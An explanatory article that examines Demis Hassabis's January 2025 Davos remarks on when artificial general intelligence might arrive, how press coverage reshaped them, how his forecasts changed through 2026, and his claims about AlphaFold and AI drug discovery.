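# Demis Hassabis at Davos 2025 on the timing and risks of artificial general intelligence

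## What did Hassabis say about AGI and hype at Davos in January 2025?

Demis Hassabis is a British AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014, and as Google DeepMind it is now one of a few laboratories that build the most capable AI models. Its long-term goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI system that can match people in every kind of mental work. Hassabis came to the subject through games, and the University of Cambridge quotes him on the programs he wrote as a teenager to play Othello on an Amiga 500. In 2024 he and his colleague John Jumper won a share of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold2, a system that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins.

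Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, spoke at the World Economic Forum's Annual Meeting in Davos, held from 20 to 24 January 2025 (World Economic Forum, 2025). His answer about when AGI would arrive was looser, and in one respect more bullish, than the "five to ten years" given in press reports. Hunt (2026) reported that by October 2026 he had shortened his forecast to two to three years.

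### A session about biology

The session, called Folding Science, ran from 08:30 to 09:00 on Tuesday 21 January. Alison Snyder, a journalist at the news site Axios, moderated it. Hassabis spoke alongside Ardem Patapoutian, a neuroscientist at Scripps Research who won the 2021 Nobel Prize in medicine for work on the sense of touch. They spent most of the half hour on proteins, drug design and the brain. Snyder turned to general intelligence only near the end, when she said she had four minutes left for two more questions. Hassabis gave his forecast in answer to the second.

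The fullest written record is the transcript in Digital Watch's *Folding Science* (2025), which was evidently produced by speech-recognition software and contains errors. Lee Sedol, the Go champion whom a DeepMind program beat in 2016, appears as "Lisa Doll". Some of Snyder's questions appear in Hassabis's answers, so at one point Hassabis seems to ask himself whether biology is uniquely suited to AI and then reply that in some sense it is. Most of the errors are harmless, but two are in the answer on AGI.

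### What he meant by AGI

Hassabis defines AGI fairly strictly. In an interview released the same week (Kantrowitz, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*), he described it as a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans have. He added that he would want it to behave consistently and robustly across every cognitive task. A system that excels at most tasks but fails oddly at a few would not qualify.

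Other companies define AGI differently. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has historically defined it as an autonomous system that outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work", according to TIME. TIME also described a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that ties AGI to a profit figure of about $100 billion. A system could in principle meet either test without inventing a scientific theory, which Hassabis requires. So two people who agree about where the technology is heading can still give different dates for AGI, and Hassabis's definition makes his date later.

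At Davos, Snyder asked Hassabis whether human intelligence was a flawed yardstick that might distract from more useful kinds of machine. Hassabis answered that the human mind is the only known example of general intelligence, possibly the only one in the universe, and for now the only proof that general intelligence can exist. He said researchers will probably find other architectures that deliver it once they understand intelligence at a more fundamental level.

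He then gave a more theoretical reason, which he said he thinks about more. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following fixed rules. Alan Turing described it in 1936 and showed that one such machine can imitate any other. Hassabis started from the idea that a Turing machine can model anything computable, and said the brain is probably a type of Turing machine. If engineers could reproduce all of human cognition in a machine, they would know that it had the full power of a Turing machine and could in theory compute anything.

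This is a reasonably good argument that AGI is possible. If the brain is a kind of computer, nothing in principle stops another computer from doing what it does. Hassabis qualified that premise with "probably", and philosophers who doubt that thinking is computation would reject it. But the argument doesn't help predict when AGI will arrive. An ordinary laptop with enough memory already has the power of a Turing machine in this sense. In January 2025 nobody had the right program to run on it, and the theory can't be used to estimate how long finding one will take.

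### The answer on timing

In her last question to Hassabis, Snyder said that some technology leaders had shortened their timelines for AGI, in some cases within the previous eight weeks. She had heard him say that a lot of breakthroughs were still needed, and she asked why he believed that and whether it had changed.

Hassabis began by saying that much of the progress in AI was real but the hype had gone too far, which he found a bit unfortunate, though he said it often happens in very hot areas. He called AI "over-hyped in the near term" and "under-appreciated in the medium to long term". Earlier in the session he had called 2025 very exciting, and he expected big breakthroughs in mathematics before the year ended. His complaint was about people who expected AGI itself that soon. This was a standing view of his, and The Decoder's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis says AI is both overhyped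 and underhyped* reported the same two judgements from a podcast.

Hassabis then gave his first number, a "five, 10-year timescale". In the transcript, he says he still thinks people understand how revolutionary the technology will be on that timescale, but he had just called AI under-appreciated, so he must have said that people *don't* understand it. The sentence is about the size of AI's effect on the world over five to ten years and does not mention AGI.

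He then turned to what AGI would still require. He first said "one or two other things", then a small handful of probably big breakthroughs, and then "It might be none. It might be just scaling from here." Scaling means improving AI with more computing power, more data and larger models, rather than new methods. But he suspected that one or two things were missing, and said those would take "more of a five-year timescale". The transcript again attributes the next question, about what those things are, to Hassabis, though Snyder almost certainly asked it. Hassabis named reasoning, planning and full creativity.

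Hassabis guessed about five years, assuming that something is missing. He left open the chance that nothing is, in which case AGI could come sooner, but didn't say how likely that was. He may have meant five years to make the missing discoveries, with more time needed to build a full system, or five years for the whole process. His wording allows either, but I lean towards the second reading because Snyder had asked about timelines for AGI and Hassabis was contrasting his own with those of people who said "this year, next year".

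Hassabis was probably sincere in leaving room for scaling, since it had already surprised him and he had good reason to think it could do so again. A few minutes earlier, he had told Snyder he was surprised that relatively simple ideas had scaled into the large models of the day. His examples were backpropagation, the standard method for adjusting a neural network to reduce its errors, and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward. He was most surprised that models had learned language without anyone building concepts into them.

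### How it became "five to ten years"

PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind CEO* (2025), a trade-press report on the session, reported Hassabis as saying that AGI could come in five to ten years, but only after a couple of major breakthroughs. He had given that range for AI's transformative effect, and he only suspected that breakthroughs would be needed. PYMNTS left out the possibility that scaling alone would be enough. It also said he criticised people who expected AGI in "months", when he was criticising forecasts of that year or the next. Digital Watch's summary was more accurate about the range, which it applied to AI's "full transformative potential", but it also left out the remark about scaling.

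The famous headline, *AI that can match humans at any task will be here*, came after Davos. Under it, Browne (2025) reported for CNBC that Hassabis expected AGI in the next five or ten years. The fuller copy of that story on Newsio places the remark at a briefing in DeepMind's London offices on Monday 17 March, eight weeks after Davos. There he does seem to have applied the range directly to AGI, saying that it would start to emerge in that period. So "five to ten years" fairly reports what Hassabis said in March 2025, but only loosely what he said in January. A day after the London briefing, the headline of Burleigh (2025), *Google DeepMind CEO says that humans have just over 5 years*, dropped the upper end of the range, although the article kept it.

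The short version makes it sound as though Hassabis had ruled out AGI before 2030, which he had not. This may matter little to a casual reader, since five years falls inside five to ten. The short version also leaves out the fact that he gave no probabilities. Someone who thought scaling had a 5% chance of being enough could have given the same answer as someone who thought it had a 40% chance, and a government or company planning for AGI would want to know which. Surveys of AI researchers do ask for probabilities. In one cited by TIME, more than 2,700 researchers collectively gave a 10% chance that AI could outperform humans on most tasks by 2027.

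The interview with Kantrowitz, a technology journalist who runs the newsletter Big Technology, makes the Davos answer look less like a fixed position. He published it on 23 January 2025, two days after the session, and says it took place at Google DeepMind's offices in London. He gives no recording date, but it most likely took place before the Davos trip, since Hassabis was in Switzerland on the 21st. It is easy to confuse with a second interview, which Kantrowitz recorded live at Davos in January 2026. In the London interview, Hassabis first said that AGI was "probably a handful of years away". When Kantrowitz suggested a couple of years, Hassabis gave a longer estimate: "I think we're probably three to five years away."

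Hassabis gave three figures in about two months: three to five years in the interview, about five at Davos, and five or ten in March. They overlap, and nothing suggests that he changed his mind in between. It seems more likely that he roughly thought AGI was several years away, probably more than two, and expressed this differently depending on who was asking and what number they had just suggested. The interview figure is the best candidate for his January forecast, since it is the only range he gave that month for AGI itself.

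### Money and rival forecasts

During the session, Hassabis suggested, without naming anyone, that people who predicted AGI in 2025 or 2026 might have "slight ulterior motives", such as "raising a lot of money and things like this".

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is an obvious candidate. He was at Davos the same week and told CNBC, as Browne reported, that AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" would emerge in two or three years. Kowatek's *Anthropic chief says AI could surpass “almost all humans at almost everything”*, a copy of an Ars Technica report, described Anthropic's talks at the time over a $2 billion funding round that would value the company at $60 billion. Yet Amodei hedged about as much as Hassabis did. In remarks to the Wall Street Journal at Davos, which Windows Central reproduced, he said he did not know whether it would be 2027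 and thought it could plausibly take longer, though not much longer. He also distanced himself from the term AGI. His estimate of two to three years overlaps with Hassabis's three to five at three years.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, fits the description less well than one might expect. In *Reflections*, a blog post published that month, Altman (2025) wrote that his company was now confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". He gave no date, and predicted only that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" during 2025. He told Bloomberg that AGI would probably come during Donald Trump's term, which ends in January 2029, within Hassabis's own three to five years. On 20 January, the day before Folding Science, he responded to online rumours that OpenAI already had AGI. *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations* (Nolan, 2025) reports his reply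 that the company had not built it and that fans should cut their expectations a hundredfold.

Elon Musk, who ran the start-up xAI, and Amodei, in his bolder forecasts, are better examples of the timescale Hassabis was mocking. TIME reported that both had said AI could outsmart humans by 2026.

Many academics shared his suspicion. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) quoted Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt, who said that the companies had made big investments which "have to pay off". In the same article, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge offered a kinder explanation, that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to work at the companies betting on them. If he is right, the short forecasts could be sincere and still be biased. A founder who needs money has a reason to say "two years" whether or not it is true, so listeners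 should give the forecast less weight, but the founder's motive is at best weak evidence about when AGI will come.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, was more sceptical than Hassabis. In a Davos session transcribed in the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology*, he predicted a new paradigm of AI architectures within three to five years, but gave no date for human-level AI. In his view, a new paradigm was needed because large language models (systems trained on huge amounts of text to predict and produce language) could not understand the physical world, keep persistent memories, reason or carry out complex plans. Hassabis gave Kantrowitz the same three-to-five-year range and named some of the same gaps. But LeCun considered language models the wrong approach, while Hassabis thought that, with enough scaling, they might turn out to be all that AGI required. Hassabis had also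 said that models could apparently learn a good deal about the physical world just from text and video, whereas LeCun called predicting video with the techniques behind language models "completely intractable".

In *6 Key AI Conversations from Davos 2025*, a round-up of the week, McKay (2025) combined these forecasts into a single "2-5 year window for transformative breakthroughs", presenting predictions about different things as a consensus.

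Google's revenue paid for DeepMind, so Hassabis did not need venture capital to keep the laboratory running, which gave him some freedom to criticize those who did. But he also had products to promote. In *Demis Hassabis on what’s next after his Nobel Prize*, an interview published on 24 January (Albergotti, 2025), he called Gemini, Google's family of general AI models, by far the best of its kind at handling images and sound along with text. He also described Google's in-house chips as a competitive advantage. He led Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-design company, and had opened the Davos session by boldly predicting that it would have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of the year.

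A forecast of several years, with one or two discoveries still to make, also suited Google's position. Albergotti noted that the company's slower start had made it look slightly behind its rivals. That would be a serious problem if AGI were a year away, but if AGI depended on fundamental research, the advantage would go to whoever had the deepest research laboratory, and Hassabis had a strong claim to run it. This doesn't make his forecast insincere, and he had less to gain from a short timeline than Amodei or Altman did. Still, he invited listeners to be skeptical of other people's dates, and the same skepticism applies to his, though perhaps less strongly.

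## What did he think was missing, and how has his forecast changed?

At Davos in January 2025, Hassabis named reasoning, planning and full creativity as gaps in existing AI systems. He said most about creativity, for which he had two favourite tests. According to the Digital Watch transcript, the first was whether a system could come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, from what Einstein knew in the early 1900s. He thought no existing system could get anywhere close. The second was whether a system could invent the board game Go, "rather than just play a great move in Go".

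Both tests depend on the difference between solving a problem and posing one. Hassabis told Snyder that AI might soon settle a complicated conjecture (a mathematical statement that somebody believes but nobody has proved), but that it could not yet come up with a new one. In Hassabis and Manyika (2026), *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, an interview with a Google colleague, he called asking the right question the hardest part of science. He thought it much harder to come up with, for example, the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, than to solve a difficult problem.

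He said less about planning at Davos but explained it two months later, in remarks that appear in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind CEO Demis Hassabis predicts first AGI systems within decade*. Researchers had built programs that plan well in small, closed worlds such as Go, where a program can calculate exactly what the board will look like after any move. A program that has to book a holiday or run an experiment can't calculate the results of its actions so exactly. To predict them, it needs what researchers call a world model, an internal picture of its surroundings. Hassabis thought that world models were improving and that the hard part was combining them with planning.

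By January 2026 his list of missing abilities was longer. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, quoted him saying that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI. Hassabis now wanted systems that could learn from a few examples, keep learning, remember things for longer, and reason and plan better. He told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that continual learning "has not been cracked yet". In February he added consistency, complaining that systems could win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and still make mistakes in elementary maths (Mathrubhumi, 2026).

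Hassabis named many gaps while still saying that AGI might need only "one or two more breakthroughs". Both could be true if a single advance closed several gaps. That is possible, because a system that could keep learning would probably remember better too. The list may also have grown because better models made their remaining faults easier to see.

### A way around the gap

Hassabis also suggested at Davos in 2025 that AI might make discoveries by a more "brute force" route. A system would first map what people already know. It would then search outward from what he called the leaf nodes, the points where that knowledge stops, until it reached something new. He thought this could work in at least some areas of science.

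His example was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Go has about 10<sup>170</sup> possible positions, far too many to check. As he explained to Manyika, AlphaGo learned which moves were plausible, followed only the most promising lines of play, and picked the move most likely to lead to a win. It still found moves that nobody had seen before, in a game people have played for more than 2,000 years. Hassabis said in a talk at Stanford's business school (McDowell, 2026) that he had been waiting for an AI to produce a novel idea before he used AI for science. His team started AlphaFold as soon as it got back from the match.

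AlphaGo is decent evidence that a search can find things people have missed, but much weaker evidence that a search could pass Hassabis's own tests. He told Manyika that a problem suits today's methods if it has a huge space of possible answers, enough data or a simulator to learn from, and a clear objective. AlphaGo had a clear objective because every game of Go ends in a win or a loss, but there is no agreed score for how good a scientific question is or how elegant a new game is.

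General relativity is an even worse fit. Einstein replaced Newton's basic picture, in which gravity is a force acting across fixed space, with one in which matter bends space and time. It isn't obvious why a search that starts at the edge of existing knowledge would go back and replace its foundations.

In the same session, Patapoutian offered some limited evidence to the contrary. Every few months he asks an AI system that has information about his work what else he should study. One of its ten ideas was a project his team had already started. This suggests that models can propose sensible projects, but one match in ten is far less than coming up with a theory like relativity.

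### What the mathematics shows

Hassabis had expected AI to make big breakthroughs on conjectures in 2025. That July, a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. This was impressive, but the people who set Olympiad problems already know the answers, so the problems are not conjectures. Hassabis and Manyika also cite Google DeepMind work from September 2025 on new solutions to century-old problems in fluid dynamics, which is closer to real research. Hassabis was roughly right about the pace but a few months early on the famous conjectures, which were resolved in 2026.

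In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026) reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

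In 1939, Ott-Heinrich Keller posed the Jacobian conjecture about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. He conjectured that if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant has the same nonzero value everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. By July 2026, a counterexample from work with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is very quick to check but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

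In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann had posed in 1859. Hassabis had used it as an example of a question that AI could not have come up with.

People posed all three questions at least 80 years before AI helped settle them. An AI model found the argument against Erdős's conjecture, and another played a central part in finding the counterexample to Keller's. These results meet the easier half of Hassabis's test, solving problems, but they don't show whether AI can meet the harder half, posing them.

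Calling these results "easier" may understate them, though. Mathematicians who settle an old conjecture usually have to pose smaller conjectures and invent new objects along the way. Tao's remark suggests that Fable's contribution went beyond trying every possibility. The gap between solving and posing could therefore be narrower than Hassabis's examples suggest. But none of the three results is a new question that other mathematicians will want to spend years on.

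AI's progress in mathematics may also be a poor guide to its progress in the rest of science. Hassabis said in a Davos session in January 2026, transcribed in Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI*, that coding and mathematics are easier to automate partly because people can verify the output. A chemist may have to make and test a predicted compound to find out whether it works, which takes longer.

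### The Einstein test

In 2026 Hassabis proposed an experiment based on his relativity example, which press reports call the Einstein test. He described it on 17 February in the Indian Institute of Science's *Fireside Chat* (2026), when the moderator asked which capability would make him say "That's AGI!" He suggested training a system on knowledge up to about 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. (The transcript prints "1950", an obvious slip.) He thought AI was still a few years from passing the test.

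The test is useful partly because the examiners know the right answer and the system has never seen it. If an AI invented entirely new physics instead, checking the result could take decades.

But the test is less precise than it sounds, because the cut-off keeps changing. It was 1911 in India and 1910 in Hassabis and Manyika. In *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, a Chinese report, 程 (2026) gives a version that stops at 1901 and asks for Einstein's 1905 papers. The difference matters because by 1910 Einstein had already published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable over a small region, which was his starting point for general relativity. Only a system with one of the later cut-offs would have that idea in its training data.

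Far less text survives from before 1911 than modern models train on, so a system might fail because it had too little training data. The wording of the prompt also matters, because a researcher who asks for a theory of gravity that agrees with special relativity has already posed the question, which Hassabis considers the hardest part. A stricter version of the test forbids outside hints, but then it is unclear how anyone would get the system to start working on gravity.

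### The forecasts since March 2025

Hassabis's forecast has changed less steadily than the headlines suggest. At a TIME event in April 2025, he gave a 50% chance of AGI within five to ten years, according to Booth's *AI Leaders Debate Progress, Safety, and Global Impact at TIME100 Summit*. This could mean even odds by 2030 or by 2035. In December 2025, he still told Axios that AGI was five or ten years away, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026).

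At Davos in January 2026, the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes, reminded Hassabis that he had given a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. He replied that he was "still on the same kind of timeline". Later in the session he described his timelines as five to ten years. The two answers don't quite match, because five years from January 2026 is January 2031, after the decade ends.

IANS's *AGI on the horizon, AI a huge opportunity for India's youth* (2026) reports that in February Hassabis said AGI was five to eight years away. By April he was calling it very likely within five years, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).

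At Stanford he predicted AGI in 2030, plus or minus a year. The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at “species-level transition”* (2026) dates the talk to 22 May, though some reports date the forecast to June, when the transcript came out. He gave a similar date a few days later in Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). The forecast of two to three years came in a Wall Street Journal profile in October, which is summarised in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026).

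| Date | Forecast | Probability | Implied arrival | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Five to ten years | None | March 2030 to March 2035 | The Decoder |
| 23 April 2025 | Within five to ten years | 50% | By April 2030 or by April 2035 | Booth |
| December 2025 | Five or ten years | None | December 2030 to December 2035 | 24matins |
| 20 January 2026 | "Same kind of timeline" as end of the decade | 50%, in the moderator's words | By the end of 2030 | Digital Watch |
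| 20 January 2026, later in the session | Five to ten years | None | January 2031 to January 2036 | Digital Watch |
| 18 February 2026 | Five to eight years | None | February 2031 to February 2034 | IANS |
| April 2026 | Within five years | "Very likely" | By April 2031 | 澎湃新闻 |
| 22 May 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | None | 2029 to 2031 | McDowell |
| 26 May 2026 | Around 2030, with 2029 possible | None | 2029 or 2030 | Axios |
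| October 2026 | Two to three years | None | October 2028 to October 2029 | Kanchwala |

The number of years in a forecast falls as time passes even if the expected date stays the same, so the implied date is a better measure of change. The middle of the March 2025 range was 7.5 years away, in September 2032. The middle of the October 2026 range was 2.5 years away, in April 2029. The wait had shrunk by five years, but 19 months had passed between the two forecasts, so the implied date moved about three years and five months earlier.

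Hassabis mainly stopped believing in the slow scenarios. His earliest date for AGI moved up 17 months, from March 2030 to October 2028, while his latest date moved up nearly five and a half years, from March 2035 to October 2029.

Whether Hassabis's forecast for AGI has moved closer depends on the starting point. In the interview that Kantrowitz published in January 2025, he said three to five years. The middle of that range is January 2029, three months earlier than the middle of his October 2026 range, so his forecast has not moved closer since that interview. Either he moved his dates later in the spring of 2025 and earlier again in 2026, or he was never very precise.

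By Davos in January 2026, his disagreement with Amodei had become largely about whether AI could speed up its own development. Amodei thought models might do most or all of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months, and that this would speed up work on the next models. Hassabis wasn't sure AI could keep building better AI without people involved. He also counted working robots as part of AGI, and said that hardware could slow progress.

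By May he was more confident. He told Axios that the industry seemed to have found the right technical path, and pointed to agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Coding agents were already making engineers much more productive, which he called "soft self-improvement". At Stanford he said that several things he had expected later were arriving together. He also admitted to Axios that he had chosen some provocative terms to make governments and economists take AGI more seriously. That admission was about his language more than his dates, but it is a reason to treat both with a little caution.

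His job had also changed by the time he gave the two-to-three-year forecast in October. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported in August that he was becoming the laboratory's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, while Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and the development of Gemini. The October report in 澎湃新闻 still calls him chief executive.

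He also had less reason to promote the next product. In August, Google's next flagship model was months late and senior researchers had left, so a short timeline did not make the company look good. This makes the forecast slightly more believable. But his new role centred on AGI strategy and science, which looks more urgent if AGI is close.

Other forecasters also shortened their timelines. Nextgov/FCW reported in November 2026 that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), every author expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. These milestones differ from Hassabis's AGI, but his dates no longer look especially cautious or bold.

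### Can anyone check the forecast?

Kate Crawford, an AI scholar who was on the April 2025 panel with Hassabis, dismissed AGI as a marketing term. Booth reported that she complained that nobody has a benchmark to show when a system has reached AGI.

In answer to this kind of objection, Hassabis told Manyika that he would consider a system a candidate only after several clear cases of invention, such as new physics, a conjecture that mathematicians find meaningful, or a game as elegant as Go. Researchers would then search exhaustively for flaws. He thought language models would fail at that stage, because an ordinary person can easily find things they can't do.

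This standard is more demanding than the one most companies use, and it addresses part of Crawford's complaint. But two careful people could still look at the same system in 2029 and disagree about whether Hassabis had been right, because "meaningful" and "elegant" are matters of judgement and an exhaustive search for flaws has no clear stopping point.

Missing probabilities also make Hassabis's forecasts hard to score. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Even his clearest forecast, a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade, will score 0.25 whether or not AGI arrives by then, so it can't earn him much credit or blame.

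The October forecast has no probability attached. If he meant an 80% chance of AGI by October 2029, his Brier score would be 0.04 if AGI arrived by then and 0.64 if it didn't. If he meant 50%, his score would again be 0.25 either way.

Hassabis might defend the vagueness with what he said at Stanford, that some of his peers were "way too certain" and that there was "just huge uncertainty" about what comes next. That uncertainty is a good reason to give a wide range, and an equally good reason to attach a probability to it.

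## What did he promise for science, and what has been delivered?

Most of Hassabis's claims about biology at Davos are easier to check than his AGI forecast. AlphaFold had been in use for years, and he described it accurately apart from a few numbers. The drugs he hoped to develop with it have taken longer than he predicted.

### From a sequence to a shape

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and biologists write it as a string of letters. In the body the chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Reading the letters is easy, but finding the shape by experiment takes months or years per protein, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021). By 2021 researchers had done it for about 100,000 proteins, out of billions of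 known sequences. A computer can't try every shape, because an average protein could take roughly 10<sup>300</sup> of them, as Hassabis told Manyika.

AlphaFold2 starts by searching databases for related proteins, mostly from other species, and lining up their sequences. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one is often accompanied by a compensating mutation in the other, so positions that change together are probably close to each other. The network keeps one table for the aligned sequences and another for every pair of amino acids in the chain, and repeatedly updates each table from the other. It also checks together the three pairs formed by any three amino acids, because the distances between them have to make a possible triangle.

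A second part of the network builds the shape. It starts with every amino acid at the same point in space, then moves and rotates them into place. The system runs its answer back through the whole network several times to refine it, and gives each amino acid a confidence score.

Hassabis said predicting a protein's structure takes a few seconds. Jumper and colleagues report that, on a single graphics processor, it takes about 36 seconds for a chain of 256 amino acids and just over two hours for one of 2,500, not counting the database search. That is slower than he said, but the difference is small compared with years of laboratory work.

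### A billion years of PhD time

Google DeepMind later predicted structures for about 200 million proteins, which Hassabis described as all the proteins known to science. His rule of thumb is that one structure takes a PhD student five years, so 200 million would take a billion years of PhD time, a figure he told Snyder he always likes to give.

The arithmetic is right, but the billion years includes every AlphaFold prediction as if it were a finished structure. After five years the student has measurements of a real protein, while AlphaFold gives a prediction that may be good in one part of the chain and poor in another. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024* (Varadi, Bertoni and colleagues, 2023) explains how to read the confidence scores, which run from 0 to 100. Above 90, a prediction is generally accurate enough to study the site where a drug might bind. Between 70 and 90 the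 path of the chain is usually right, and between 50 and 70 users should be careful. Below 50 the predicted chain often looks like spaghetti, and that stretch probably has no fixed shape.

His figure also counts many near-copies. Researchers sorted the database's 214 million proteins by sequence and then by shape into 18.8 million groups. Solving one protein from each group would take 94 million years at Hassabis's rate, less than a tenth of his figure. That is still far too long to be practical, so his point holds. His "all" is a slight exaggeration, because the database leaves out viral proteins and very long chains.

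### Learning from its own predictions

Hassabis also explained how his team trained AlphaFold2. The team started with about 150,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that experimenters had filled over 50 years. He said this wasn't enough, so they generated nearly a million predictions, picked the 200,000 to 350,000 that the system rated most accurate, and added them to the training data.

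Jumper and colleagues describe the same method with different numbers. They used a trained network to predict structures for 355,993 sequences, before filtering, and kept only a high-confidence subset. They don't mention a million. They also write that AlphaFold could reach high accuracy from the experimental structures alone and that adding predictions improved accuracy considerably, so Hassabis made the extra data sound more essential than it was. His 150,000 is easier to reconcile with their 100,000 unique proteins, since the archive holds many structures of the same or nearly the same protein.

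A system that trains on its own output can learn its own mistakes. This was a real danger because three-quarters of the examples in the final round of training came from predictions. The team removed many of the bad predictions by filtering for confidence. They also trained the final network from scratch and gave it cropped proteins with fewer related sequences, so that it couldn't easily reproduce the earlier answers. But these steps wouldn't reliably catch a mistake the first network had made with high confidence. Researchers need to test the system on real structures it has never seen to catch those, as Hassabis said at Davos.

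The best-known test of this kind is CASP, the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction, held every two years. Teams try to predict structures that experimenters have recently solved but not yet released, so nobody can train on the answers. In 2020, AlphaFold2's median error in the position of the chain was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

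Jumper and colleagues then tested AlphaFold2 on thousands of structures released after its training data ended. For those without a close relative in the training set, the median error was 1.46 ångströms, somewhat worse than at CASP but about the width of an atom. This is strong evidence that the system had not just been learning its own errors. However, its accuracy falls sharply when a protein has fewer than about 30 known relatives, and it performs poorly on proteins whose shape depends mainly on the other proteins around them.

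### What Patapoutian used it for

Patapoutian, who called himself a hobbyist in AI, is a useful witness because he had no AI product to sell. He studies ion channels, proteins that let charged particles through a cell's membrane, and his laboratory found one that senses pressure. When he was a student, researchers had solved the structures of only a few membrane proteins. Better electron microscopy later made this work much more practical, but solving a structure could still take years. Now he types in a protein's sequence to get a predicted structure.

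His first example was a set of mutations that make his channel too active. He can change one amino acid in the sequence and use AlphaFold to predict how the structure changes, which he said would otherwise take at least a year or two of research. This is probably the use that needs the most checking. AlphaFold relies heavily on the sequences of related proteins, and changing one amino acid barely changes which proteins it finds, so it could miss a real effect.

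Patapoutian's other example was a search for small molecules that would block the channel and might relieve pain. About ten years earlier, he and the drug company Novartis had tested three million compounds in the laboratory, and none worked. More recently, his group had used virtual screening, in which a computer estimates which molecules would fit a protein's structure, and he said they were "starting to find them".

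Finding a hit after three million failed attempts is impressive, and it is the session's best evidence that AlphaFold helps with drug discovery as well as basic biology. But he gave no numbers, and the new search may have covered different molecules from the old one. A molecule that blocks a channel also needs much more development before it could become a medicine.

### From one protein to a whole cell

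Proteins move and interact, but AlphaFold2 gives only a still picture of one. Hassabis described AlphaFold3, released in 2024, as the next step. It predicts how a protein fits together with one other molecule, which can be another protein, a strand of DNA or RNA, or a small molecule such as a drug. He wants to model pathways next, which are chains of reactions in a cell, and eventually a whole "virtual cell". He told Manyika that a yeast cell might be the first, because it is simple but also an entire organism. Biologists could then run most of their experiments on a computer and use the laboratory to confirm the results.

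Patapoutian explained that the whole cell matters because experimenters usually pull a protein out of the cell to look at it, and so lose track of where it was. A protein that is common in a neuron might all sit at the tip, doing one specific job, and measuring the total amount wouldn't show that.

He also asked Hassabis where the data would come from, since drug companies keep most of theirs secret. The problem grows when proteins are studied in combination. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which allow about 200 million possible pairs and even more larger combinations. Hassabis answered that his teams could pay contract laboratories to fill the most important gaps, generate synthetic data, use physics simulations, and develop algorithms that learn from fewer examples. Partnerships may also help. *MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug Discovery* (Robinson, 2026)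 reported in November that the drug company MSD would combine its own data with Isomorphic's system for cancer research.

These answers are sensible for pairs of molecules but less convincing for a cell. AlphaFold had 150,000 solved examples to learn from and a blind test to check its predictions. Patapoutian says biologists know remarkably little about how proteins are arranged inside living cells, so a virtual cell would have much less to learn from and would be harder to check. Hassabis called the virtual cell a dream and gave no date for it.

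### The drug trials planned for 2025

Hassabis also asked why AI couldn't speed up drug discovery as much as it had sped up structure prediction. It takes many years to get from choosing a target, usually a protein involved in a disease, to having a drug ready for the clinic, and he hoped to cut that to months or even weeks. The AI would have to design a molecule that binds tightly to the right part of the target and to nothing else in the body.

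Isomorphic has made progress on the design step. In February 2026 it published results for IsoDDE, its drug design system. On the hardest cases, those least like its training data, IsoDDE placed a small molecule correctly about half the time, twice as often as AlphaFold3, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). IsoDDE also estimates how tightly a molecule will bind. These results come from the company's own tests. At that accuracy, the system mainly helps chemists decide which molecules to make and test first.

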